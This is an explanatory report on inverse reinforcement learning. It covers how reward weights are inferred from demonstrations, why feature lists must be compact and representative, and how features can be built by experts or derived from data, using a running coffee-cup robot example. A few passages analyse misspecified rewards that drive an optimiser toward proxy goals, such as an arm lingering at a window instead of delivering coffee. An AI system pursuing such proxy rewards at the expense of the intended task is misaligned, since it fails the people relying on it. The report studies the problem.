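# Expert-built features for inverse reinforcement learning: why experts' knowledge is hard to formalise and how to elicit it

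## How reward inference works and where features enter

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), or reward inference, is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. The input is behaviour, such as a recording of a person driving a car or guiding a robot arm. The output is a reward function, a rule that gives every situation a number, higher for situations the person likes better. IRL is named after reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tackles the reverse problem, in which a program receives a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. Stuart Russell described IRL in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, derived three algorithms for it. Economists have long studied a closely related problem, dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and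 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields, and the largest published application they know of is a model of travellers' route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

IRL is useful in practice because reward functions are hard to write by hand, whereas the desired behaviour is often easy to demonstrate. Engineers tend to adjust reward functions until the machine behaves acceptably. IRL usually considers only rewards that can be expressed with a fixed list of features, which someone has to write.

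### States, actions and the missing reward

A robot arm might have to carry a cup of coffee across a desk with a laptop on it. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, here the angles of the arm's joints and the positions of the cup and the laptop. An action is a movement the arm can make from that state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state.

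The usual framework for all this is the Markov decision process. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state after an action), a reward function R and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect:

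E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure. In reinforcement learning, the program has access to R, at least through the rewards it receives, and searches for an optimal policy. In IRL, the learner has some trajectories and, in the classical version, every part of the Markov decision process except R. It must find the R that best explains those trajectories.

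### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

If R is zero in every state, every policy earns zero, so every policy is optimal, including the one the person followed. A reward of zero everywhere is therefore always a solution, but it is useless because it fits any behaviour equally well.

It has a great deal of company. Ng and Russell characterised the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. In the form in which Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues (2013), in *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice*, restate the result, R is a list with one number per state, P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, and a* is the action the person takes. The person's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

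(P_a* − P_a)(I − γP_a*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The term (I − γP_a*)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state if the person carries on as before. The difference P_a* − P_a compares where the person's own action leads with where a would lead. The inequality therefore requires that switching to another action would not increase long-run value in any state. If R satisfies the inequality, so does ten times R, and so does the sum of any two rewards that satisfy it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, so recording more of the same behaviour does not help.

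To choose among the rewards that fit a person's behaviour, Ng and Russell added a tie-breaker, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains in some detail. Their algorithm favours a reward that makes the person's action much better than the next best, and it subtracts a penalty for large rewards, which pushes most of the reward values to zero. This is sensible, but nothing in the person's behaviour supports the algorithm designer's preference for simple rewards with wide margins.

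### Features and the linear reward

One number per state is in any case hopeless for the robot arm, whose joint angles vary continuously. The standard remedy is to describe each state by a few features. A feature, or basis function, written φ, turns a state or a trajectory into one number that describes an aspect that may matter. The reward is then a weighted sum:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s), or R = w · φ for short

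Each weight w determines how much its feature raises or lowers the reward. The learner uses a fixed set of features and estimates only the weights.

Suppose the cup example has three features, which measure at each moment whether the cup is above the laptop, whether it is tilted, and how far it has just moved. Summed over a trajectory, they give the seconds spent above the laptop, the seconds spent tilted and the metres travelled. The arm can take path A, straight over the laptop; path B, around the laptop with the cup level; or path C, a slightly shorter way around on which the cup tilts. Suppose the person's true weights on the three features are −1, −2 and −1, in that order, so a second of tilt is as bad as two extra metres of travel.

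| Path | Seconds above the laptop | Seconds tilted | Metres travelled | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1.0 | −5.0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | −7.5 |

Path B is easily the best. The learner now has three unknowns to estimate instead of an unlimited number, but some ambiguity remains. If the weight on each metre is −1, B remains the best path for any laptop weight below −0.15 and any tilt weight below about −0.03, so a person would choose B whether she was mildly uneasy about the laptop or terrified for it. No setting of the three weights can express a concern outside the feature list, such as how close the cup passes to her sleeve.

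### Why it can be enough to match feature totals

If the weights are so hard to pin down, it may seem surprising that IRL works at all. The explanation comes from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who asked what a learner needs in order to do as well as the person it watches. They define the feature expectations of a policy π as the discounted total of each feature that the policy can expect to accumulate:

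μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Because the reward is linear, the weights factor out of the sum, and the value of a policy is w · μ(π). If the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations are within ε of the demonstrator's, the two policies differ in value by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The learner therefore does nearly as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, without identifying the weights.

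Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations from the recordings. It then looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is small enough, it stops. Otherwise it computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. The number of recordings sufficient for their guarantee grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of features, k. In a test on a 128-by-128 grid with 64 features, the algorithm needed fewer recordings when the researchers told it which features had nonzero weights.

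The guarantee covers rewards that are linear in the listed features. If a reward is only approximately linear in them, the possible loss grows with the size of the discrepancy, so how well matching works depends on which features were chosen.

Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment illustrates what a suitable feature list can do. In their simulator, the car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. Fifteen features describe the scene, five for the car's position across the road (three lanes and two verges) and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoids collisions and a "nasty" one that hits as many cars as possible. The algorithm used the same fifteen features for all five styles, and gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the nice style and +0.234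 for the nasty one. Abbeel and Ng judged by inspection that the learned driving resembled the original in every case, but they had no true reward to score it against.

### People who follow a reward imperfectly

So far the person has always taken the best path. Real people wobble, get distracted and misjudge distances, and a learner that expects perfection may find that no sensible reward fits what it saw. Most current work therefore treats the person as noisily rational: better trajectories are more likely, but any trajectory is possible. In formula, the probability of a trajectory ξ is

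P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all the trajectories on offer, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β measures how consistently the person follows the reward. At β = 0 the choice is pure chance, and as β grows the best path takes nearly all the probability.

With the rewards in the table and β = 1, the exponentials are 0.0067 for A, 0.2019 for B and 0.0006 for C. The person picks B with probability 0.2019 / 0.2092, or about 0.97, A with probability 0.03 and C hardly ever. At β = 0.1, a person with the same preferences would pick B with probability of only 0.44.

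Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived this exponential form differently in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the demonstrator's average feature totals, and they argued for the one that adds no further assumptions, which is the one with the highest entropy. In a world without chance outcomes, this distribution is the formula above without a separate β, because scaling all the weights has the same effect as changing β. (Weights of −1, −2 and −1 with β = 1 give the same predictions as −2, −4 and −2 with β = ½.) Fitting the model means adjusting each weight until the predicted feature totals equal those in the data, so the best fit satisfies Abbeel and Ng's matching condition. Economists use the same exponential choice rule, as Rawat and Rust show. According to Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse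 Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a closely related method, maximum causal entropy IRL, had become the most popular formulation in machine learning by 2022.

The noisy model lets us reject the all-zero reward. Zero weights give each path a probability of one third. If the person carries the cup ten times and takes B every time, those choices are about 41,000 times more likely under the true weights than under zero weights.

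It does not remove ambiguity in general. In the cup example, even unlimited observations of this desk would tell the learner only how much more often the person takes B than A, and B than C. Those two quantities are not enough to determine three weights. Weights of roughly −1.15, −2.03 and −2 would predict the same choices as the true ones, although they belong to a person who dislikes distance twice as much. Telling these two people apart requires a different scene. On a desk without a laptop, where the choice is between level paths of 1.0 and 1.6 metres, the shorter path has a probability of 0.65 under the true weights and 0.77 under the rival weights. Cao and colleagues similarly prove that, for a class of problems that includes such noisy choice, demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity.

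Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, which counted the miles on each category of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the turns of each kind. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the one the driver took, against 72% for a model that predicts the fastest route. The gain is modest, and much of what the drivers did could be predicted by assuming only that they wanted to arrive quickly.

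### Expert, designer and demonstrator

IRL researchers commonly call whoever is being observed "the expert", a convention that Arora and Doshi adopt explicitly. The term obscures a distinction between three roles that is important for features. The demonstrator is the person whose behaviour the learner observes. The domain expert is skilled in the task itself and need not know any programming or mathematics. The designer is the engineer who builds the learning system and usually writes the features. In the cup example, the demonstrator guides the arm across the desk, the domain expert might be a waiter who has carried full cups for twenty years, and the designer is the engineer who chose laptop, tilt and distance as features.

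Kunapuli and colleagues treat the demonstrator and the domain expert as separate roles, though one person may fill both, because someone can act badly in real time and still give good advice on reflection. In their artificial example, the demonstrator moves at random on a ten-by-ten grid. These demonstrations contain no useful information, so the method can learn only the zero reward from them. When an expert adds that moving north-east is better than moving north or east in each of nine cells on the diagonal, the method recovers a reasonable reward.

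In the driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng filled all three roles themselves. They could drive competently, yet they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well. They observe that the aim can be stated in English, perhaps as personal happiness, but is hard to express as a function of the states. In the taxi study, the roles were divided: the drivers knew the city and supplied the routes, while the researchers chose the features from the characteristics in their road data. The researchers assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, among other things. The 22 features capture stress only as far as road types and turns are proxies for it.

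When the person writing the features is not the person who knows the task, it is natural to want the features to reflect the expert's knowledge. This report examines three claims about doing so. The first is that features should come from domain experts, who know which aspects of a task matter, although some algorithms, such as that of Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, generate their own basis functions from demonstrations. The second is that experts cannot easily write features themselves, because a feature has to return a number in every state and their knowledge seldom comes in that form. The third is that interaction can help, because questions, demonstrations and dialogue may draw out what an expert could not have written unaided. How well it helps is far from settled. Preferences are simpler to ask for than features, yet Drago, Mussi and Metelli, in *Online Compatible Reward Identification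 from Preference Feedback*, still consider eliciting them effectively a fundamental open problem.

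## What makes a feature set compact and representative

Inverse reinforcement learning with a fixed feature list assumes that it is easier to name what matters than to say exactly how much it matters. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) credits this argument to Abbeel and Ng, and both pairs of researchers take the features as given. Whoever writes the list has to make it representative, so that it leaves out nothing the person cares about. They also have to keep it compact, which means short and with few enough duplicates for the learner to work out which entries matter.

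### Two definitions that pull apart

A feature set is representative to the extent that some choice of weights reproduces the person's reward. Syed and Schapire measure the shortfall by the representation error,

ε_R = min_w max_s |R*(s) − w · φ(s)|

where R* is the true reward. For any given weights, there is a state in which the weighted sum is furthest from the true reward. The representation error is the smallest such gap that any weights can achieve, so a perfectly representative set has an error of zero.

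Two states with the same feature values receive the same learned reward, whatever the weights. If their true rewards differ by D, the representation error is at least D/2. In the cup example, the three features have no error because the person's reward is a weighted sum of them. Without the laptop feature, a level, motionless cup has the same feature values above the laptop as beside it. One second above the laptop is worth −1 and one second beside it is worth 0, so the error is at least 0.5.

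Compactness depends on the number of features, k, and on redundancy. A set is redundant if some list of weights c, not all zero, gives c · φ(s) = 0 in every state. Any weights w then assign the same reward as w + c in every state, so no behaviour can distinguish the two. If c · φ(s) is merely close to zero everywhere, behaviour can distinguish w from w + c in principle, but only with a great deal of data.

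Adding a feature never increases the representation error, since the learner can always give it a weight of zero. A designer who cared only about representativeness could therefore keep adding features until there was one per state. That set can represent anyone's reward, but it gives the learner no information about states it has not seen. A single feature equal to the person's own reward would be both perfectly representative and as compact as possible. The two properties therefore conflict only because the designer does not know what the person values and has to include guesses. Someone who knows the task could, in principle, include fewer guesses.

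### The price of a longer list

Abbeel and Ng give a number of demonstrations, m, that is enough for their algorithm to come within ε of the demonstrator's value with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The result assumes that every feature lies between 0 and 1, that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, and that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The algorithm must also be able to compute the best policy for any reward it tries. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, no policy can be worth more than 10. For the learned policy's value to be within 1 of the demonstrator's with 95% probability, about 2,900 demonstrations are enough for three features and about 42,500 for thirty. These are worst-case guarantees, and far less data can be enough in practice. The driving experiment used fifteen features and two minutes of driving per style.

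Syed and Schapire reduce the dependence on k to a logarithm:

m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

Here ε′ is one third of what remains of ε after subtracting 2ε_R/(1 − γ) and some smaller computational errors. The factor k disappears because the proof limits the error in the worst-estimated feature total instead of the combined error in all of them, which is enough to limit the error in value when the weights add up to 1. Under the same settings, and with no representation error, the bound is about 8,600 demonstrations for three features and 12,800 for thirty. Because of the division by three, it is the weaker of the two guarantees for lists of fewer than nine features.

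They believe that the same analysis would work for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, so the saving in demonstrations is probably not due to the new method. The method does reduce computation, because the number of iterations grows with ln k instead of k ln k. It also uses knowledge of whether more of a feature is good or bad, which a domain expert can often supply without a formula. If the arm can find a path with less tilt and less travel than the demonstrator's, and no more time above the laptop, that path is better whatever the exact weights are, so the learner can outperform the demonstrator.

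Syed and Schapire's bound includes both properties, so their effects can be compared. Going from three features to thirty multiplies the sufficient number of demonstrations by about 1.5. A representation error of 0.025 multiplies it by four, and at 0.05 there is no guarantee, however many demonstrations there are. In the cup example, with the weights scaled to add up to 1, leaving out the laptop feature gives an error of at least 0.125. By this measure, leaving out an important feature is much worse than including a few irrelevant ones.

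This comparison holds for imitation in the environment where the demonstrations took place, where matching feature totals is enough. A learner that must carry the reward to a new desk needs the weights themselves, and long lists become more expensive. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses the environments in which a noisily rational expert demonstrates. They assume a linear reward on known features and a known level of noise. After a warm-up phase, their bound on the loss in any of those environments shrinks, up to logarithms, as

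d⋆ · d_U / (number of demonstrations)

The number d_U counts the independent directions in weight space that the available environments can reveal. A new independent feature can increase d_U by one, but an exact duplicate of a feature doesn't change it. In a deterministic world, d⋆ is proportional to d_U, so ten times as many independent features could require a hundred times as many demonstrations. Choosing environments well can offset some of this increase. On sets of 100 random mazes, choosing the most informative maze each time achieved with 20 demonstrations what cycling through the mazes achieved with 100. For environments outside the set, Villin and colleagues add an error term for weights that matter there but that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations don't reduce this error.

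### Rewards that fit for the wrong reason

A longer list also gives the learner more ways to explain the same behaviour. Suppose the designer adds a fourth feature, seconds beside the window, because the desk stands next to one. Both paths around the laptop include two seconds there, and the straight path includes none. Weights of 0 on the laptop, −2 on tilt, −1 on distance and +2 on the window then predict the same choices between A, B and C as the true weights, but they wrongly imply that the person does not care about the laptop and likes being beside the window.

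In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call the rewards compatible with all the available feedback the feasible set. They observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the action whose worst loss over the set is smallest. Suppose the true weights and the window-lover's weights are the only two candidates, and the arm faces a desk with a laptop but no window. Going straight loses 3.4 if the person cares about the laptop, and going around loses 0.6 if she does not, so the arm goes around. If the feasible set is large, however, even the best action may have an unacceptable worst case, and they then suggest getting more feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee.

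Another response is to prefer sparse rewards, those with few nonzero weights. This is reasonable when most of the listed features are irrelevant, as in Abbeel and Ng's grid experiment, where each feature had a 90% chance of a zero weight. But sparsity can't replace knowledge of the task. With all four features available, five different rewards with only two nonzero weights reproduce the person's choices at the desk. Three of them penalise tilt and add either a penalty for time above the laptop, a bonus for time beside the window, or a bonus of 5.67 for every metre travelled. The other two give tilt no weight and add a bonus of 59 per metre to either a bonus for time above the laptop or a penalty for time beside the window. The true reward has three nonzero weights, so it is not among the five.

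Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply the preference for simplicity to the features themselves. They let the reward change over time and look for the smallest set of features whose weighted sums can explain a noisily rational policy throughout. If each column of a table holds the reward at one moment, the number of features needed is the table's rank, the size of the largest set of columns in which none is a weighted sum of the others. Minimising rank is hard in general, so they solve an easier approximate problem. The method requires the transition probabilities and at least an estimate of the policy, and they tested their algorithms in small grid worlds.

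If the person's preferences never change, the reward itself is the only feature needed. The method can therefore find several features only where preferences vary. The features it finds are not unique, since suitable mixtures of them fit equally well, and none is guaranteed to correspond to a notion such as "above the laptop".

### Deleting the laptop feature

If the designer forgets the laptop feature and lists only tilt and distance, the only reward that fits is the one that penalises tilt and adds 5.67 per metre, implausible as it may seem. Paths A and B tie on tilt, at zero seconds each, and A is 0.6 metres shorter, yet the person takes B about 97% of the time. There are two ways to explain this.

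One explanation of her choices is that she likes long paths. Weights of +5.67 per metre and −1.78 per second of tilt reproduce her choices between A, B and C exactly, so the fit doesn't reveal that anything is missing. But on another desk with no laptop, where she chooses between level paths of 1.0 and 1.6 metres, the learned weights give the longer path a probability of 0.97, while her true weights give it 0.35. An arm that maximises the learned reward will make pointless detours that are as long as possible.

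The other explanation is that her choices of B are errors. A designer who finds a preference for distance absurd can forbid positive weights on it, and Syed and Schapire's method uses this kind of knowledge about signs. The model then can't make B more likely than A. At best, the two are equally likely under the model, and her consistent preference for B has to be chance. If the weight on distance is even slightly negative, the arm carries the coffee straight over the laptop. This model at least fits badly, and a later section describes methods that use a poor fit to detect missing features.

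The missing feature has therefore changed the meaning of the remaining features. The designer was right to list tilt and distance, since the person cares about both. But the learned weight on distance has the wrong sign, because distance was the only listed feature that could account for her avoiding the laptop.

### When an omission does harm

Matching feature totals does not avoid the problem either. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, consider a teacher whose reward depends on a set of features and a learner who has access only to certain combinations of them. A matrix A, the learner's "worldview", turns the true feature totals μ into the totals Aμ that the learner can match. Demonstrations of the best policy are all the learner needs if A is the identity matrix, but the paper shows by example that they do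 not guarantee good performance otherwise.

In the cup example, A deletes the laptop entry. After observing path B, the learner searches for a path with no tilt and 1.6 metres of travel. A level 1.6-metre path that weaves over the laptop for six seconds matches exactly, but its true reward is −7.6, compared with −1.6 for B and −5.0 for the direct path.

Whether this can happen depends on the reward and the environment. If the true weights can be written as w* = Aᵀv for some v, then w* · μ = v · Aμ, and matching the learner's totals still guarantees the right value. This would hold if the list contained two features that added up to the seconds above the laptop. The omission is also harmless when no other policy shares the demonstrator's totals. If the arm can only take paths A, B and C, then B is the only level path of 1.6 metres, so a learner that matches totals will choose it even with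 no feature for the laptop. The more paths the arm can take, the more likely it is that another one shares the demonstrator's totals.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla also give an example in which a learner gets a better worst-case result from a teacher who demonstrates an inferior policy than from one who demonstrates the optimal policy. This is a problem for the usual practice of recording the most skilled person available, because a demonstrator can adapt her demonstration to the learner only if she knows something about what the learner is missing.

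*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when optimising an incomplete objective is counterproductive, without modelling inference. In its model, the world has L attributes that people value and limited resources to provide them. A person gives a machine a single objective that covers only J of these attributes (J < L), and the machine optimises it indefinitely.

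Scarcity matters because an optimiser can improve the listed attributes by taking resources from the unlisted ones. With the correct weights on tilt and distance but no laptop feature, the arm shortens its path by 0.6 metres but spends four seconds above the laptop. If the shortest path avoided the laptop, omitting the feature would do no harm. It also matters that the person can't revise the objective, because someone who could would presumably step in after seeing the arm pass over the laptop once.

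The outcome can be worse than this model suggests, because reward inference may also get the weights on the listed features wrong. The learned bonus for distance makes an arm travel as far as it can, so its true reward is at most −3 if it can travel three metres and at most −10 if it can travel ten.

### Simulated users with the wrong features

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested both kinds of mistake. Their method is meant for assistive robots such as exoskeletons, whose wearers may care about outcomes such as the energy they use. The wearer tries one setting after another and says whether each is better or worse than the last. From these answers and the measured outcomes, which are its features, the method learns which outcomes each setting produces and which ones the wearer prefers.

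Park and Collins ran the method on simulated users, whose responses and preferences they drew at random from families of smooth functions. To test the effect of wrong features, they used ten outcomes and either withheld relevant ones from the learner or added extra ones. They then measured how often the learner mispredicted which of two new outcomes the user would prefer. Missing features increased the error sharply, while extra features caused only a modest increase, which they attribute to spreading a fixed number of questions over a larger space. They recommend keeping any moderately plausible feature, but not adding weakly motivated measurements indiscriminately.

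The result agrees with the asymmetry in Syed and Schapire's bound, though the simulation may exaggerate that asymmetry. The simulator draws each outcome's response to the settings independently, so the remaining outcomes are poor substitutes for a missing one. In a real body, effort, heart rate and fatigue probably rise together, so omitting one might matter less.

The method was also allowed many comparisons, up to 1,000. With eight outcomes and a correct list, the best questioning strategy needed about 413 comparisons to reduce the error to 10%, which would take nearly 14 hours at two minutes each. Extra features could do more harm when a person will answer only a few dozen questions. Park and Collins have not yet tried the method on people.

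### Redundant, badly shaped and correlated features

A feature list can have faults other than a missing feature. Each list below has a different fault, yet can reproduce the person's choices between A, B and C exactly.

| Fault | Features on the list | Weights that fit exactly | Where the reward can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Tilt, distance | −1.78, +5.67 | On a desk without a laptop |
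| Redundant | Laptop, tilt, a second measure of tilt, distance | −1, any two numbers that add up to −2, −1 | Where the two measures of tilt disagree |
| Badly shaped | Whether the path crosses the laptop at all, tilt, distance | −4, −2, −1 | Where every path crosses the laptop |
| Correlated with the cause | Window, tilt, distance | +2, −2, −1 | Where the window and the laptop are in different places |

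Redundancy is the mildest of these faults. As long as the two measures of tilt agree everywhere, the arm behaves the same whether their weights are −1 and −1 or −10 and +8, though the second pair would confuse anyone reading them. Redundancy can still bias what the learner infers from limited data, because many methods discourage large weights by penalising their squares. A single weight of −2 incurs a penalty of 4, whereas two weights of −1 incur a total penalty of only 2. Listing tilt twice therefore biases the learner towards explaining the demonstrations by tilt.

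A badly shaped feature measures the right thing in the wrong way. Suppose the arm has to cross the laptop and can either clip a corner, spending one second above it and travelling 1.3 metres, or go over the middle, spending four seconds above it and travelling 1.0 metre. The true rewards are −2.3 and −5.0. A feature that records only whether the path crosses the laptop gives −5.3 and −5.0, so the arm goes over the middle. Park and Collins found a related limit in their simulations, where a linear reward model never got below 10% error even with the correct outcomes, because the users' preferences were not linear in them. A later section covers how to find the right formula for a named concern.

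A feature correlated with the true cause is harder to notice, since it can work perfectly while the correlation lasts. On the original desk, avoiding the laptop and passing the window are the same thing. On a desk with no window, the window feature is always zero and the arm takes the short way over the laptop. If there is a window, the learned reward is +2 for every second the arm spends at it, so an arm with no deadline maximises its reward by stopping there and never delivering the coffee.

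*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple case of this kind. An agent can wait at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means, or go on to a terminal goal with a large reward, M. After reaching the terminal goal, it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the learned reward is correct except that it also gives M/20 at the instrumental goal, the policy with the highest average learned reward is to stay at the instrumental goal. This result holds only if M is large, the wait between visits to the terminal goal is long, and the agent can collect the small reward indefinitely. A deadline would limit the damage, but the arm would still have learned a reward for passing the window, which the person did only to keep her coffee away from the laptop.

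## Whether features should come from experts or from data

An engineer who has never served coffee might forget to include the laptop as a feature, but a waiter with twenty years' experience probably would not. The case for asking the waiter has three premises. First, a learner needs a limited list of features, because otherwise too many rewards fit the same behaviour. Second, people who do a task know which aspects of it matter. Third, they know this even for situations missing from the demonstrations, so the waiter can warn the designer about a crowded doorway when the demonstrations only show the arm crossing a desk. If so, a learner given the same demonstrations should behave better in new situations with experts' features than with other features.

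Several methods obtain features without consulting anyone who does the task, and in a few direct comparisons these features outperformed hand-picked ones. However, each method depends on a choice a person made beforehand, and that choice often contains much of the knowledge the method appears not to need.

### Combining simple components

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) starts from a large collection of component features, which are simple facts about a state. Its algorithm, FIRL, joins the relevant ones with "and". If the designer has listed "above the laptop" and "the cup is full", FIRL can build a feature for carrying a full cup over the laptop. This feature would suit a person who minds a full cup passing over the laptop but doesn't mind an empty one.

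FIRL alternates between an optimisation step and a fitting step, as Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli summarise in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The optimisation step looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal while staying close to a weighted sum of the current features. The fitting step then grows a regression tree on that reward, splitting the states by one component at a time until the states in each branch have similar rewards. Each final branch becomes a feature. The tree adds a split where the old features grouped together states that need different rewards. The algorithm then returns to the optimisation step with the new features.

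In a test on a simulated highway, a "lawful" driver averaged a speed of 2.41 in the simulator's units. The policy learned with FIRL averaged 2.31, while the one learned with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm averaged only 1.05. FIRL's misprediction rate was 22.9%, against 38.6% for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and 42.7% for a random baseline. Levine and colleagues also tried a rival method that builds new features but cannot discard irrelevant ones. It mispredicted 27.2% of the time, no better than a plain linear method. When they started it with a single feature known to be relevant, whether the car was driving at speed 1, the rate fell to 24.1%, but the car still sometimes sped in the right-hand lane.

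These results support the premise that a learner needs a limited list of features, but they don't show that an expert has to limit it, because a program did most of that work. The expert contributed earlier, by supplying the components. Choi and Kim write in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that both FIRL and their own method assume that a domain expert supplies every component that might be relevant.

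Their version of the highway has 31 components: four for speed, three for the lane, and 24 for the distance to the nearest vehicle of each type. A component can appear in a conjunction, appear negated or be absent, so there are 3³¹ possible conjunctions, more than 600 trillion. The simulated driver likes to go fast but slows down near police vehicles. The learner discovered that police matter at high speed, which is a considerable achievement in a space that large, but the components it was given already included police as a vehicle type.

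Choi and Kim treat the feature list as unknown. Their prior favours lists that use few components, and they sample lists and weights according to both this prior and how well they explain the demonstrations. They tested the method on a grid of coloured objects. The reward was +1 close to both a colour-one and a colour-two object, −2 close to colour one only, and 0 elsewhere. Their method found four features where FIRL produced 21, because their features can overlap, while FIRL's tree gives each state exactly one feature.

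Two of the four features mention a third colour, which has no effect on the true reward, and one has a substantial weight of −7.29. The demonstrations evidently contained an accidental pattern. Because the features are short formulas, an expert who knew the task could remove the third colour in seconds, which is a rather different job from writing the features.

### Products of state variables

If hand-made features contribute more than is acknowledged, a natural next step is to generate them mechanically. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) takes as candidate features every variable in the raw state and every product of two variables, including squares. For d variables, that gives d + d(d+1)/2 candidates. If the robot arm has seven joints, and the cup and the laptop have three coordinates each, the state has 13 variables and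 there are 104 candidates. A learner that matches the demonstrator's totals for every candidate reproduces the mean and covariance of the demonstrator's states.

Baimukashev and colleagues then filter the list. Under the noisily rational model, the logarithm of a trajectory's probability is its reward minus a constant, so the total of a feature that matters should tend to rise or fall with that logarithm. They estimate how common each state is in the demonstrations and multiply these estimates along each trajectory to get its probability. They score each candidate by how well it alone predicts the logarithm of that probability, keep the best, and use maximum entropy IRL to find the weights. In the follow-up *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024), Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues add products of three variables and estimate how likely each state is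 given the one before it.

Both papers compare selected features with features that the researchers picked by hand. The numbers below are average scores under each task's true reward, so higher is better. The first three tasks come from the original paper and the four simulated walking robots from the follow-up.

| Task | Hand-picked features | Selected features | State variables only | Program trained on the true reward |
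|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (swing up and balance) | −214 | −217 | −468 | −157 |
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 93 | 455 | 8 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swing two links up to a height) | −500 | −135 | −500 | −74 |
| Ant | 1,095 | 2,236 | 1,681 | 1,970 |
| Hopper | 975 | 2,110 | 1,222 | 2,901 |
| Walker2d | 1,233 | 3,108 | 1,157 | 4,242 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,991 | 5,514 | 4,923 | 6,806 |

The selected features did better than the hand-picked ones on six tasks and about as well on the pendulum. On Ant and Hopper, the hand-picked features did worse than the unprocessed state variables, although scores on Ant varied widely. Selection itself also seems to help, since a learner given all the candidate features scored only 115 on CartPole. On Acrobot, the full list did as well as the selected one, at −132, so the hand-picked list probably lacked something essential.

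The comparison undermines the assumption that anyone who understands a system well can list the right features for it. The researchers who picked the features used their knowledge of the systems and some trial and error, but on most of these tasks they still did worse than the filter. This does not show that domain experts would also do worse, because the comparison did not involve any. The demonstrators were programs trained on rewards that the benchmarks' designers had written, and there are no practised Acrobot operators to consult.

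The tests changed only the starting conditions, so they would not reveal one weakness of the filter. At the original desk, passing the window and avoiding the laptop coincide, so the window feature and the laptop feature would get the same score whatever the person's reasons were. Products of variables have the same problem. If the laptop stays in one place throughout the demonstrations, the product of its position and the cup's position is just a multiple of the cup's position. A learner then cannot tell whether the person avoids the laptop or that part of the desk, though the waiter could easily say which.

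The filter also doesn't separate what a person likes from what she can't avoid. If every trajectory begins at the coffee machine, states near the machine are common in the data, and features that are high there can look valuable. People also still choose the state variables, and if those are only joint angles and positions, no product of them will show whether the cup is full.

### Features that fit the demonstrator's policy

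Metelli and colleagues need neither components nor candidates. They first fit a policy with k adjustable parameters to the demonstrations. If that policy is optimal for some reward, then small changes to its parameters can't improve its expected total, which gives one equation for each parameter θᵢ:

Σ d(s,a) · ∂log π(a|s)/∂θᵢ · Q(s,a) = 0

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy assigns to action a in state s, d(s,a) is the discounted number of times the demonstrator takes that action there, and Q(s,a) is the long-run value of taking it. These are k linear equations in the unknown values Q, so a program can compute basis functions whose combinations give every solution. To turn the basis functions into reward features, the method subtracts each state's average from the values for that state. It then looks for a combination that penalises departures from the demonstrator's policy as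 sharply as possible.

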